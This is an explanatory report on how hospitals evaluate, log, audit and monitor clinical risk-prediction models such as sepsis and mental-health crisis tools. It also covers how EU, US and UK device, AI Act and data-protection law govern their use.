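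The tool produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count predictions. The figures above treat a flag as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the visit. When the researchers checked each high score separately, only 2% to 4% came within four hours of sepsis. The longer period suits a list of patients to watch, and the shorter one suits an alarm that calls a nurse to the bedside, so a hospital should ask for the figure that matches how it plans to use the tool.

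By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

### A live test with mental health teams

An accurate prediction may still be of no use to clinicians. Garriga and colleagues examined this in Birmingham with a model similar to Mersey Care's. They trained it on the records of 17,122 patients who had had at least one crisis, to predict whether a new crisis would begin within 28 days. A crisis counted as new only if it followed at least one stable week.

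On past data, the model had a sensitivity of 58% at a specificity of 85%. About 4% of predictions were followed by a crisis, so roughly 14% of flags would have been correct. A model that used only diagnosis and the time since the last crisis had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.797 for the full model, so the other data helped only modestly.

From November 2018 to May 2019, the researchers gave predictions to 60 clinicians in four community teams. Every two weeks, each team received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. The clinicians reviewed 1,011 cases and filled in two feedback forms, the second a week after the first.

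The clinicians disagreed with only 7% of the predictions, but in 65% of cases they were already managing the risk, and in 15% they had been in contact with the patient within the past week. The list led them to plan contact they would not otherwise have made with about one patient in eight, by phone in 5% of cases and through a visit in 8%.

They rated the predictions useful in 64% of cases. The predictions helped them manage their caseload in 28% of cases, try to prevent a crisis in 19% and notice that a patient was getting worse in 17%. Opinion varied between teams. One team found the predictions no use in 71% of cases, and the researchers could not explain why.

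This is good evidence that clinicians will work with such a list, but weaker evidence that the list helps patients. The study had no comparison group, and "useful" was the clinicians' own judgement. Nobody could check whether the 19% would have had a crisis, because clinicians would have had to ignore the warnings, which the researchers considered ethically and legally unacceptable. Hospitals face the same difficulty whenever they evaluate a tool that staff are acting on.

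### What a log must hold

If a patient has a crisis and his family asks why nobody acted sooner, an investigator needs seven items from the log to reconstruct the tool's part in his care.

| Item | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | What data the model received, even if staff have since changed the record |
| Model version | Which model and data-preparation code to rerun |
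| Output | The probability that the model returned |
| Threshold | Whether that probability should have raised a flag |
| Time | Whether the flag came early enough to help |
| Viewer | Who had the flag on screen, and when |
| Action | What the clinician did, or why they decided to do nothing |

In this case, the log shows a score of 14% at 7 a.m. on Monday, above the threshold of 10%. A nurse first opened the list on Thursday. The model had therefore worked, and the delay came from how often the team checked the list. Without a record of who opened the list and when, the trust might have replaced a good model or blamed a nurse who had never seen the warning.

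The log must also cover patients the tool did not flag. If it holds only flags, the trust can calculate how many were right but not how many crises the tool missed. The snapshot should hold the input values themselves. After the QRISK2 fault, the corrected scores used patients' latest data, so they could not be used to measure the error in the old scores.

An access log records who opened, changed or exported a patient's record, which helps a hospital catch staff who look up their neighbours. But a nurse can open a record without seeing the score, and software can score a patient overnight without anyone opening the record. A hospital therefore needs both an access log and a prediction log. Prediction logs contain health data, so the hospital has to restrict and record access to them as well.

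A log is less convincing if the people under investigation could have edited it. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against this in a system for supervising AI agents that coordinate care. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. Someone with enough access could still delete or replace the end of the log, so the paper calls the log tamper-evident rather than immutable. A hospital could reduce that risk by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside body. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the system only on past records.

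### What the rules require

None of the main rules on logging and monitoring lists all seven items.

| Rule | Duty | Gap for a crisis tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging of events relevant to risk and monitoring | No list of required fields for medical tools |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months | An investigation may start later |
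| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Hospitals may hold the outcome data |
| HIPAA audit controls | Hospitals must record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information | No mention of predictions |
| DCB0129 | Manufacturers of NHS health software must identify and control risks to patients | No required prediction log |
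| DCB0160 | NHS organisations must do the same for the software they deploy | No required prediction log |

Osborne Clarke's text of the amended AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. The provider of a crisis tool has to work out which events are relevant. A log that doesn't record who viewed the tool's output or what the clinician did might comply, but an investigator could not use it to explain the man's case.

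Six months is also short, because a patient may complain or sue long afterwards. But the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a hospital could justify keeping logs for longer if data protection law allows it. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could have a full description of a model but no record of what it predicted for a particular patient.

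Under Article 26, hospitals must also monitor the tool as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan under Article 72.

HIPAA's audit controls requirement is part of its Security Rule, which is meant to protect records from misuse. A hospital could meet the requirement with a good access log even if it kept no record of a tool's predictions.

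The two NHS standards each require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The organisation must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the software is acceptably safe. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it, not individual predictions. For a crisis tool, one hazard might be that the GP data stop arriving and the model treats patients as having no recent appointments. The trust could list prediction logging as a control for that hazard and would then have to show that it worked. The standards therefore give a trust a reason to log predictions well, but do not require it to.

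### The medical algorithmic audit

A log provides evidence, but someone still has to look for patterns in it. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit method that developers and hospitals can use together before or after a tool enters care.

The auditors begin with the scope, stating what the tool is for, who uses it, which patients it covers and which harm concerns them most. For a crisis tool, that harm might be a patient not receiving a call because their score was too low.

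The auditors then map each step from the data to the clinician's decision and list how it could fail. A note might arrive late, the annotation software might miss the word "denies", or a nurse might take a low score as a reason to cancel a visit. They rank these failures by severity, likelihood and how easily staff would notice them. A blank screen is less dangerous than a plausible score based on last month's data, because staff would report the blank screen. The auditors also collect the model's documents, earlier test results and any incident reports.

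Next, the auditors read the cases the tool got wrong and look for anything those cases have in common. They compare its errors between groups of patients. They also try to make the tool fail, for example by deleting a recent note or rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

The Birmingham results show why an audit should not limit its groups to age, sex and ethnicity. Garriga and colleagues found that the AUC was 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients, which deserves investigation. But the model ranked patients much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.617, when their records had no new information for a year or more. These patients may have lost touch with services.

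Finally, the auditors decide on remedies and when to repeat the audit. They might retrain the model, but a simpler remedy is often safer. If scores are unreliable for patients without recent records, the software could show "not enough information" instead of a low number, and staff could review those patients by hand. A team led by Oakden-Rayner, who helped develop the method, audited a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. A hospital could send those X-rays straight to a radiologist and use the model for the rest.

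With this method, auditors can test only for failures they think of or happen to find among the errors. An audit also covers the tool at only one point in time, so the hospital needs continuous checks between audits.

### Detecting drift

The quickest checks are on the tool's input data and the alerts it produces. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, alerts from the first Epic model jumped at 24 American hospitals even though they had fewer patients (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Counting alerts each week is enough to detect such a change.

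To track changes in the inputs, staff can use the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each category before and after:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a trust switches record systems, and the share of patients with a note from the past month falls from 80% to 60%, so the share without one rises from 20% to 40%. The population stability index is (−0.2 × −0.29) + (0.2 × 0.69), or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 call for investigation. The index shows that the inputs have changed, but not why, or whether the predictions have become worse. Nurses might be writing fewer notes, or the new system might be failing to pass them on.

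Staff have to wait for outcomes to find out whether the predictions are worse. This may take six weeks or more with a 28-day prediction window and slow data entry. They can then add up the predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of crises that occurred. If the model predicted 40 crises in a month and 60 occurred, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because a count of about 40 normally varies by about six either way. For a small ethnic group, the trust would need to combine many months of data.

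When a model's performance drops, the right response depends on the cause. Staff can repair a broken data feed. If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too low, the developer can recalibrate it. If the ranking has worsened, the developer may have to retrain it, and regulators' rules on updates can then apply. The trust should decide in advance what result would lead it to switch the tool off. Ko (2026) argues for building controls like these into the clinical software and workflow, because general principles often aren't applied there. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is still little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice.

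### When a successful tool appears to fail

These checks can mislead once clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a crisis without extra help. The team contacts all 100 and prevents 20 of the crises, so only 20 appear in the records. The tool's precision (positive predictive value) then appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before. A trust that relied on this figure might switch off a tool that was helping to prevent crises.

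Retraining can make the problem worse. In the new data, the 20 patients whom the team helped look like people who were never in danger. A model trained on those data estimates a 20% risk for patients like these 100. If the threshold is 30%, the model stops flagging them.

| Stage | Predicted risk | Flagged at 30%? | Crises per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | Yes, and the team contacts them | 20 |
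| Retrained on the results | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained again | 40% | Yes, and the team contacts them | 20 |

Real data would be less tidy, because patients differ and developers usually mix old records with new ones. But the error would remain, and it would be greatest for the patients the team helped most.

Feedback can also make a tool look better than it is. The sepsis study by Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both for a patient who did not have sepsis, and the false alarm would then count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say it has no standard solution. They are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model was introduced. A crisis tool would have the same problem if "crisis" included acceptance by a crisis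 team and the team accepted more people because of their scores.

The law deals with only part of this. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. It is less clear whether this covers a model that the developer retrains and reissues once a year. Article 10's duty to check for bias may help, because it applies especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

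### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to withhold some flags at random. If the team saw flags for only 50 of the 100 patients, about 10 of those 50 would have a crisis, compared with about 20 of the other 50. The trust would learn the tool's true precision and how much the extra care helped, but it would also fail to prevent about 10 crises. Withholding flags is hard to defend once a trust has good evidence that the tool works, but more defensible before then, or when the team can contact only half of the patients anyway. A trust could also introduce the tool to its teams in random order and compare the teams using it with those still waiting.

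*DEPLOYR* suggests regression discontinuity, a method that withholds nothing from flagged patients. With a threshold of 30%, patients who score 29% and 31% have almost the same risk, but the team sees a flag only for those at 31%. A sudden drop in crises just above the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. The method needs many patients near the threshold and gives little information about the flag's effect on those who score 80%. It also fails if the team can see the scores and calls people at 29% as well.

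Another option is statistical adjustment, in which the developer records which patients the team contacted and estimates what would have happened without the contact. *AI as an intervention* recommends a related technique, causal off-policy evaluation, to choose between models using existing data before an expensive trial. These methods assume that the records contain the reasons for clinicians' decisions. If a nurse calls a man because he sounded frightened and does not write that down, phone calls may appear to cause crises. Leaving out everyone the team contacted would not solve this, because the remaining patients would be those the nurses were least worried about.

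A trust can also keep the results of its silent test as a benchmark, since no prediction had influenced care at that point. These data become outdated as patients and services change. If a trust silently tests a new model while another is in use, the new data will be less suitable as a benchmark because the existing model's alerts affect what happens to patients.

For most trusts, the practical course is to run a long enough silent test, introduce the tool to teams in random order and log every contact that follows a flag. If the tool's precision later falls, staff should check how many flagged patients received extra help before concluding that the model is at fault. They should also refuse a retrained version unless the developer can explain how the retraining handled patients whose crises the team may have prevented.

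## Which laws decide whether a risk tool may be used on patients?

Even with lawful training data, a complete model card and a good silent test, a hospital may not be allowed to use a risk tool on patients. Live use must also comply with product law, which determines whether the tool is a medical device and who must check it, and with the rules on automated decisions, which limit how much staff may leave to software. Product law often treats a tool that a company sells differently from one that a hospital builds for itself. For example, a vendor's model that estimates each patient's risk of a mental health crisis within 28 days may face different requirements from an almost identical model built by a hospital's data team.

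### Device classes in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Official EU guidance adds that the software must do more than store, send or search data, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A program that estimates a particular patient's risk of crisis is therefore a device, while one that forecasts how many beds a ward will need next week is not. Software can be a device even if it doesn't act on the body. In a 2017 case about a Philips prescribing program, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

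Under the MDR, a product's intended purpose depends on the maker's sales material as well as its label and instructions. A vendor that claims in its brochure that the product prevents crises cannot avoid the MDR by calling it "workload management" in the manual.

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment depends on the harm those decisions could cause.

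| Possible effect of the decision | Class | Who checks the device before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III | Notified body |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb | Notified body |
| Any lesser effect | IIa | Notified body |
| Software that does not inform such decisions or monitor the body | I | Usually the manufacturer alone |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. It examines the manufacturer's quality system, technical documents and clinical evidence.

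The vendor's crisis model is at least class IIa, because teams use its scores to decide whom to treat. A notified body could reasonably argue for a higher class, because a missed crisis can end in suicide. The vendor might reply that the score is only one of several things a clinician considers. The guidance gives some support to both arguments, because under it the class depends on how much weight the information carries and how serious the patient's condition is.

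### The in-house exemption

The hospital's own model may avoid most of this. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses only within its own organisation. The tool must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, but it needs no notified body and no CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The hospital must run a quality management system, document the tool's design and performance, publish a declaration about it and review how it works in practice. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well.

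That last condition means the hospital can lose the exemption once the vendor's model is on sale, unless it has evidence that its own model is better for its patients, such as results from a silent test of both models. Under the exemption, the hospital also may not transfer its crisis model to another legal entity, such as a separate hospital in the next town, even if the model works well.

A buyer who retrains a vendor's product on local patient data may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The MDR imposes these duties on anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance, and the AI Act has a similar rule for deployers that substantially modify a high-risk system.

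### Two routes to high-risk status under the AI Act

Device law determines much of what the AI Act requires. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws, including the MDR, and needs third-party assessment. A notified body must assess the vendor's model, so the model is automatically high-risk. Some class I devices may not be high-risk, because their manufacturers certify them without third-party assessment.

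The hospital's own model also seems to fall outside this route, because the in-house exemption removes the need for a notified body. It could still be high-risk if the hospital uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. These purposes include triaging patients in emergency care and deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Annex III would probably cover a model that ranks people arriving at an emergency department, but probably not a list that prompts community nurses to make extra phone calls.

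If the use is listed in Annex III, the hospital is both provider and deployer and has the duties of each. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. A crisis model profiles people because it automatically evaluates their health, so it cannot be exempt.

Two almost identical models can therefore face very different rules depending on whether a hospital or a vendor built them. One argument for this is that a hospital knows its own records and can correct a tool quickly. But a bad score is equally dangerous to patients in either case, and the hospital data team's work may have had less outside criticism than a vendor's.

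### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Duties for uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A vendor whose tool is both a device and an emergency triage system follows the device assessment procedure.

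These duties generally don't apply to a tool that was on the market before they took effect for that kind of tool, unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore launch a crisis model in July 2028 and sell the same version to private hospitals for years. This would serve the hospitals poorly, because a model that nobody updates is likely to become less accurate over time.

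The Regulation also changed what the Act covers and how assessment works:

- **Safety components.** Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product. A scheduling feature inside a medical device could benefit. A crisis model would not, because it is a device in its own right.
- **Duplicate duties.** The European Commission may limit a requirement of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. It must not reduce the overall level of protection.
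- **Assessment bodies.** Notified bodies for medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess AI systems under the Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026.
- **Live tests.** Providers of AI in regulated products may test it in real-world conditions before certification, with safeguards. Device law's own rules on such tests still apply.

The third change is awkwardly timed because its 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin. Notified bodies can apply for full designation under the Act at any time, but a vendor should check that its own notified body has applied before planning a launch.

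When the European Parliament approved the changes in June, it said they would help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. That description is fair for medical devices, because they remained under the high-risk rules. Whether they would remain there was uncertain until May and is now uncertain again.

### The attempt to move devices out of the main rules

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For most purposes, it does not apply directly to products in Section B, which follow their own laws instead. The EU is supposed to amend those laws "in due course" to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight.

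On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The member states wanted them to stay in Section A, and the deal of 7 May kept them there.

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, argues that device law already has strict requirements for safety and performance. It says a second set of duties under the AI Act adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new products without improving safety. It also complains that industrial AI won an exemption under German pressure while medical devices did not.

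The association now hopes to get the same result from a wider reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The reform is meant to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). An evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The burden falls on many small firms, since about 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to a copy of the proposal from the Council of the European Union.

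The reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI, limit the AI Act's role, and change how the MDR classifies software. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that experts at an industry conference expected the changes to make classes clearer. If the changes also put more software in class I, fewer tools would need a notified body. Tools that no longer needed one would stop being high-risk under the present Act, even if devices stayed in Section A.

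The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states agreed their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text, so devices remain in Section A and the August 2028 date stands.

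TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, has opposed the move throughout. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that medical devices could leave the AI Act almost unnoticed through the device reform. After the committee's vote, the association said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It would rather reward manufacturers that have a proven record of quality with lighter and cheaper checks than lower the requirements for everyone.

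Both associations have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe's members pay for the checks and some of the TÜV companies are notified bodies that charge for them. Health Action International, a campaign group without that interest, argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026) that a device in Section B would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful duties attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not make up for the loss.

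MedTech Europe is partly right about the overlap. The MDR and the AI Act both require risk management, technical documents and monitoring after sale, and nobody benefits if a vendor has to document these twice. But the MDR has no equivalent of the detailed requirements on training data and bias in Article 10 of the AI Act. It also has few rules on how a hospital should supervise an AI tool. The AI Act sets those duties in Article 26, which is outside the range of articles that the EU is supposed to copy into the laws in Section B. A hospital's duty to appoint trained people to oversee the crisis model could therefore disappear unless the reform adds it separately.

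The Commission's existing power to limit duplicate duties looks like a better remedy than moving devices to Section B. The Commission can use it to remove a requirement only after someone has shown that device law gives the same protection. Moving devices to Section B would remove the requirements first, leaving patients to depend on replacement rules that may come late, as the AI Act's technical standards have.

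### Devices and decision support in the United States

In the EU, software that merely advises a clinician is still a device. In the US it may not be. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes software outside device law if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information.
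- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The vendor's crisis model can easily meet the first two, since it works on coded entries and notes. It meets the third if only clinicians see its output. The fourth is difficult because a nurse cannot review a neural network that combines 1,000 features over time, as the Mersey Care model does, the way she could review a rule that flags anyone who has missed two appointments since leaving hospital. A list of the five most important features would help her, but it would not show how the network combined them.

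In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. The 2022 version generally treated a risk score for a specific medical condition as too specific to count as a recommendation. The new version is less strict about such scores. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device law against software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives urgent warnings is still likely to count as a device, because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the reasoning behind a warning.

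The guidance recommends that vendors describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation in plain language. A vendor that wants the exemption therefore still has a reason to document much of what HTI-5 will no longer require.

These conditions also affect which model a vendor chooses to build. In Birmingham, a model with two inputs performed only modestly worse than the full one. A vendor might accept that loss to avoid FDA review. Patients would get a slightly weaker tool, but clinicians could see why it had flagged someone.

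In practice, it has been hard to predict which risk tools the FDA will regulate as medical devices. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool from the company Prenosis that also estimates the risk of sepsis, as a medical device.

US device law has no clear counterpart to the EU's in-house exemption. Practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers a health system running a model in 20 hospitals. The FDA has mostly focused on companies, so a hospital that builds a crisis model has little practical reason to expect a review.

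### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

If the vendor's model is a device, retraining it could require a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the vendor to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the vendor expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new submission.

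For example, the plan might allow retraining once a year on data from new hospitals. The vendor could release the new version only if its AUC was at least 0.78 and its sensitivity had not fallen by more than three percentage points in any ethnic group. Extending the model to children would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

The value of such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. For a crisis model, the plan should specify how the vendor will account for patients whose crises staff may have prevented.

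The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider described it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

### The US rule on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers tools built by vendors and by hospitals themselves, whether or not they are medical devices.

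Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. When judging these efforts, the government considers, among other things, the hospital's size and resources and what information the hospital had about the tool.

The duty to search for inputs such as race would not have led a hospital to the algorithm that used cost to represent need, because race was not one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital would have to compare results between groups to find the problem.

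In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the ruling did not concern decision tools. The duties on tools remained in place in October 2026, when the government cited the rule as one reason hospitals no longer needed compulsory model cards. A future administration or court could remove these duties, and they achieve little if the government does not enforce them.

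### Great Britain and the National Commission

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives, while Northern Ireland applies the EU MDR. Under the older rules, much advisory software is in class I, so the vendor can self-certify the crisis model and register it with the device regulator, the MHRA. To sell the same product in Dublin or Belfast, the vendor would need a notified body to certify it. The MHRA has said it intends to put more software in higher classes.

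Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. These duties matter more for software that nobody outside the company examined before sale.

A trust that builds a crisis model and uses it only on its own patients generally falls outside these regulations, because it has not put a product on the market. The NHS safety standards still apply. A trust that gives its model to another trust may become a manufacturer.

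The MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who studies how to evaluate medical AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Commission asked the public how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals.

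The Commission's recommendations were due in 2026, but they are not binding. The MHRA can follow some of them by changing its guidance, but moving software to a higher class or giving hospitals new duties would need new regulations. Until then, a trust that wants to buy the vendor's model has to work with the 2002 rules, and registration with the MHRA does not prove that anyone independent has tested the model.

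| | Vendor's crisis model | Hospital's own crisis model |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Class IIa or higher, with a notified body | Exempt from most duties if it meets the in-house conditions |
| EU AI Act | High-risk from August 2028 | Probably high-risk only for uses in Annex III, from December 2027 |
| US | A device unless clinicians can review the basis for its output | FDA review unlikely in practice |
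| US Section 1557 | Hospital must look for and reduce discrimination | The same |
| Great Britain | Often class I, certified by the vendor | Generally outside device law, but inside NHS safety standards |

### When a score counts as a decision

Using a tool that meets every product rule can still be unlawful if staff base decisions on its output alone. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. To rely on an exception when health data are involved, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The provision of health care, the ground it normally relies on for live use, is not enough.

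In December 2023, the Court of Justice weakened the argument most hospitals would make that Article 22 does not concern them because a clinician makes the decision. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant. The bank refused the loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision.

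The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

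The vendor's crisis model could create the same gap. Suppose the vendor runs the model on its own servers and sends the hospital a list of scores, and the crisis team sees every patient above the threshold and no one else. The team does not know how the vendor calculated the scores, and the vendor would say it made no decision. A court could well apply the SCHUFA reasoning here, although that case concerned loans and no ruling has yet extended it to a clinical score.

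If the hospital runs its own model, the gap is smaller because one organisation is responsible for both the score and the decision. But staff still have to make a real decision, and it is easy to overlook the patients for whom they make none. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a clinician could review every flag, but nobody would look at the 7,940 patients without one. The software alone determined that those patients would not get a call, and 20 of them went on to have a crisis.

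Whether that is a decision with a significant effect depends on what care the patients would have received without the tool. If the tool only adds phone calls to ordinary care, an unflagged patient loses nothing. If the hospital cancels routine visits for people with low scores, those patients lose care because of the tool, and the case for applying Article 22 is much stronger. A hospital can reduce this risk by using scores only to add care and by letting patients and staff ask for help in other ways.

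Where Article 22 applies, patients can ask how the system reached its result. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that the person can understand. Providing a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

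### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK replaced Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, provided they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

The Act keeps much tighter limits on decisions that use health data, so it changes little for a crisis model. It is more useful for its definition of a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A clinician who signs off a list without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

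The US has no general federal equivalent. Some states regulate particular uses. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care on medical grounds. That rule covers insurers' payment decisions and would not apply to a hospital's crisis list.

### Is the clinician's review real?

These laws all give developers reasons to present a tool as advice. Advice that a clinician can check may fall outside device law in the US, and in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human really makes the decision. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, and override them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

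The 2026 amendments weakened one related duty. Hospitals originally had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and a short online course would probably be enough.

Training matters because clinicians do follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All were free to disagree with the suggestions, and the law would have treated every reading as a human decision.

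A crisis tool may lead nurses into the opposite habit of dismissing its flags. If only 4% of the flags are right, a nurse who dismisses them all will be right 96% of the time. She will also have little time to check them. Two minutes for each of the 2,060 flagged patients adds up to about 69 hours, and two minutes is not enough to read a year of notes.

The share of flags that clinicians reject is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether they judge independently. In Birmingham, clinicians disagreed with only 7% of the model's predictions. They may have assessed the patients carefully and found that most were at high risk, or they may have deferred to the list. The frequent reversals in the Texas Medicare pilot are better evidence of independent judgement, though they also suggest that the AI was wrong very often.

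The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A hospital can check authority and competence from job descriptions, but it needs a test to check whether reviewers consider the data. For a random sample of patients, it could ask clinicians to record their own estimate of the risk before and after they see the score. If they move towards the score as readily when it later proves wrong as when it proves right, they are not correcting the tool's mistakes.

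## Who should do the checking, and can they afford it?

A careful hospital would first test each tool without showing staff its predictions, then log every prediction, watch for drift and study how staff respond to flags. Many hospitals cannot do all of this alone, so others may have to do part of the work, and there are four main candidates.

| Who checks | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
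| Public regulator | Can demand confidential evidence and stop sales | Sees the product, not how each hospital uses it |
| Vendor | Knows the model and can compare results from many hospitals | Profits from a good result |
| Independent laboratory or accreditor | Shares scarce expertise between hospitals | Usually depends on fees from those it judges |
| Hospital | Has the patients, the outcomes and the staff who act on flags | May lack money, skills and enough cases |

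### What hospitals do now

In the United States, much of the checking already falls to hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025, Health Affairs) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those had models from their record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. The data came from 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota.

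Hospitals with high operating margins and members of larger health systems were more likely to test their predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports the study's warning that a "growing digital divide" could threaten patient safety. Hospitals that knew less about how a model was made were also less likely to test it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using their record vendor's models tested less often than those that built their own.

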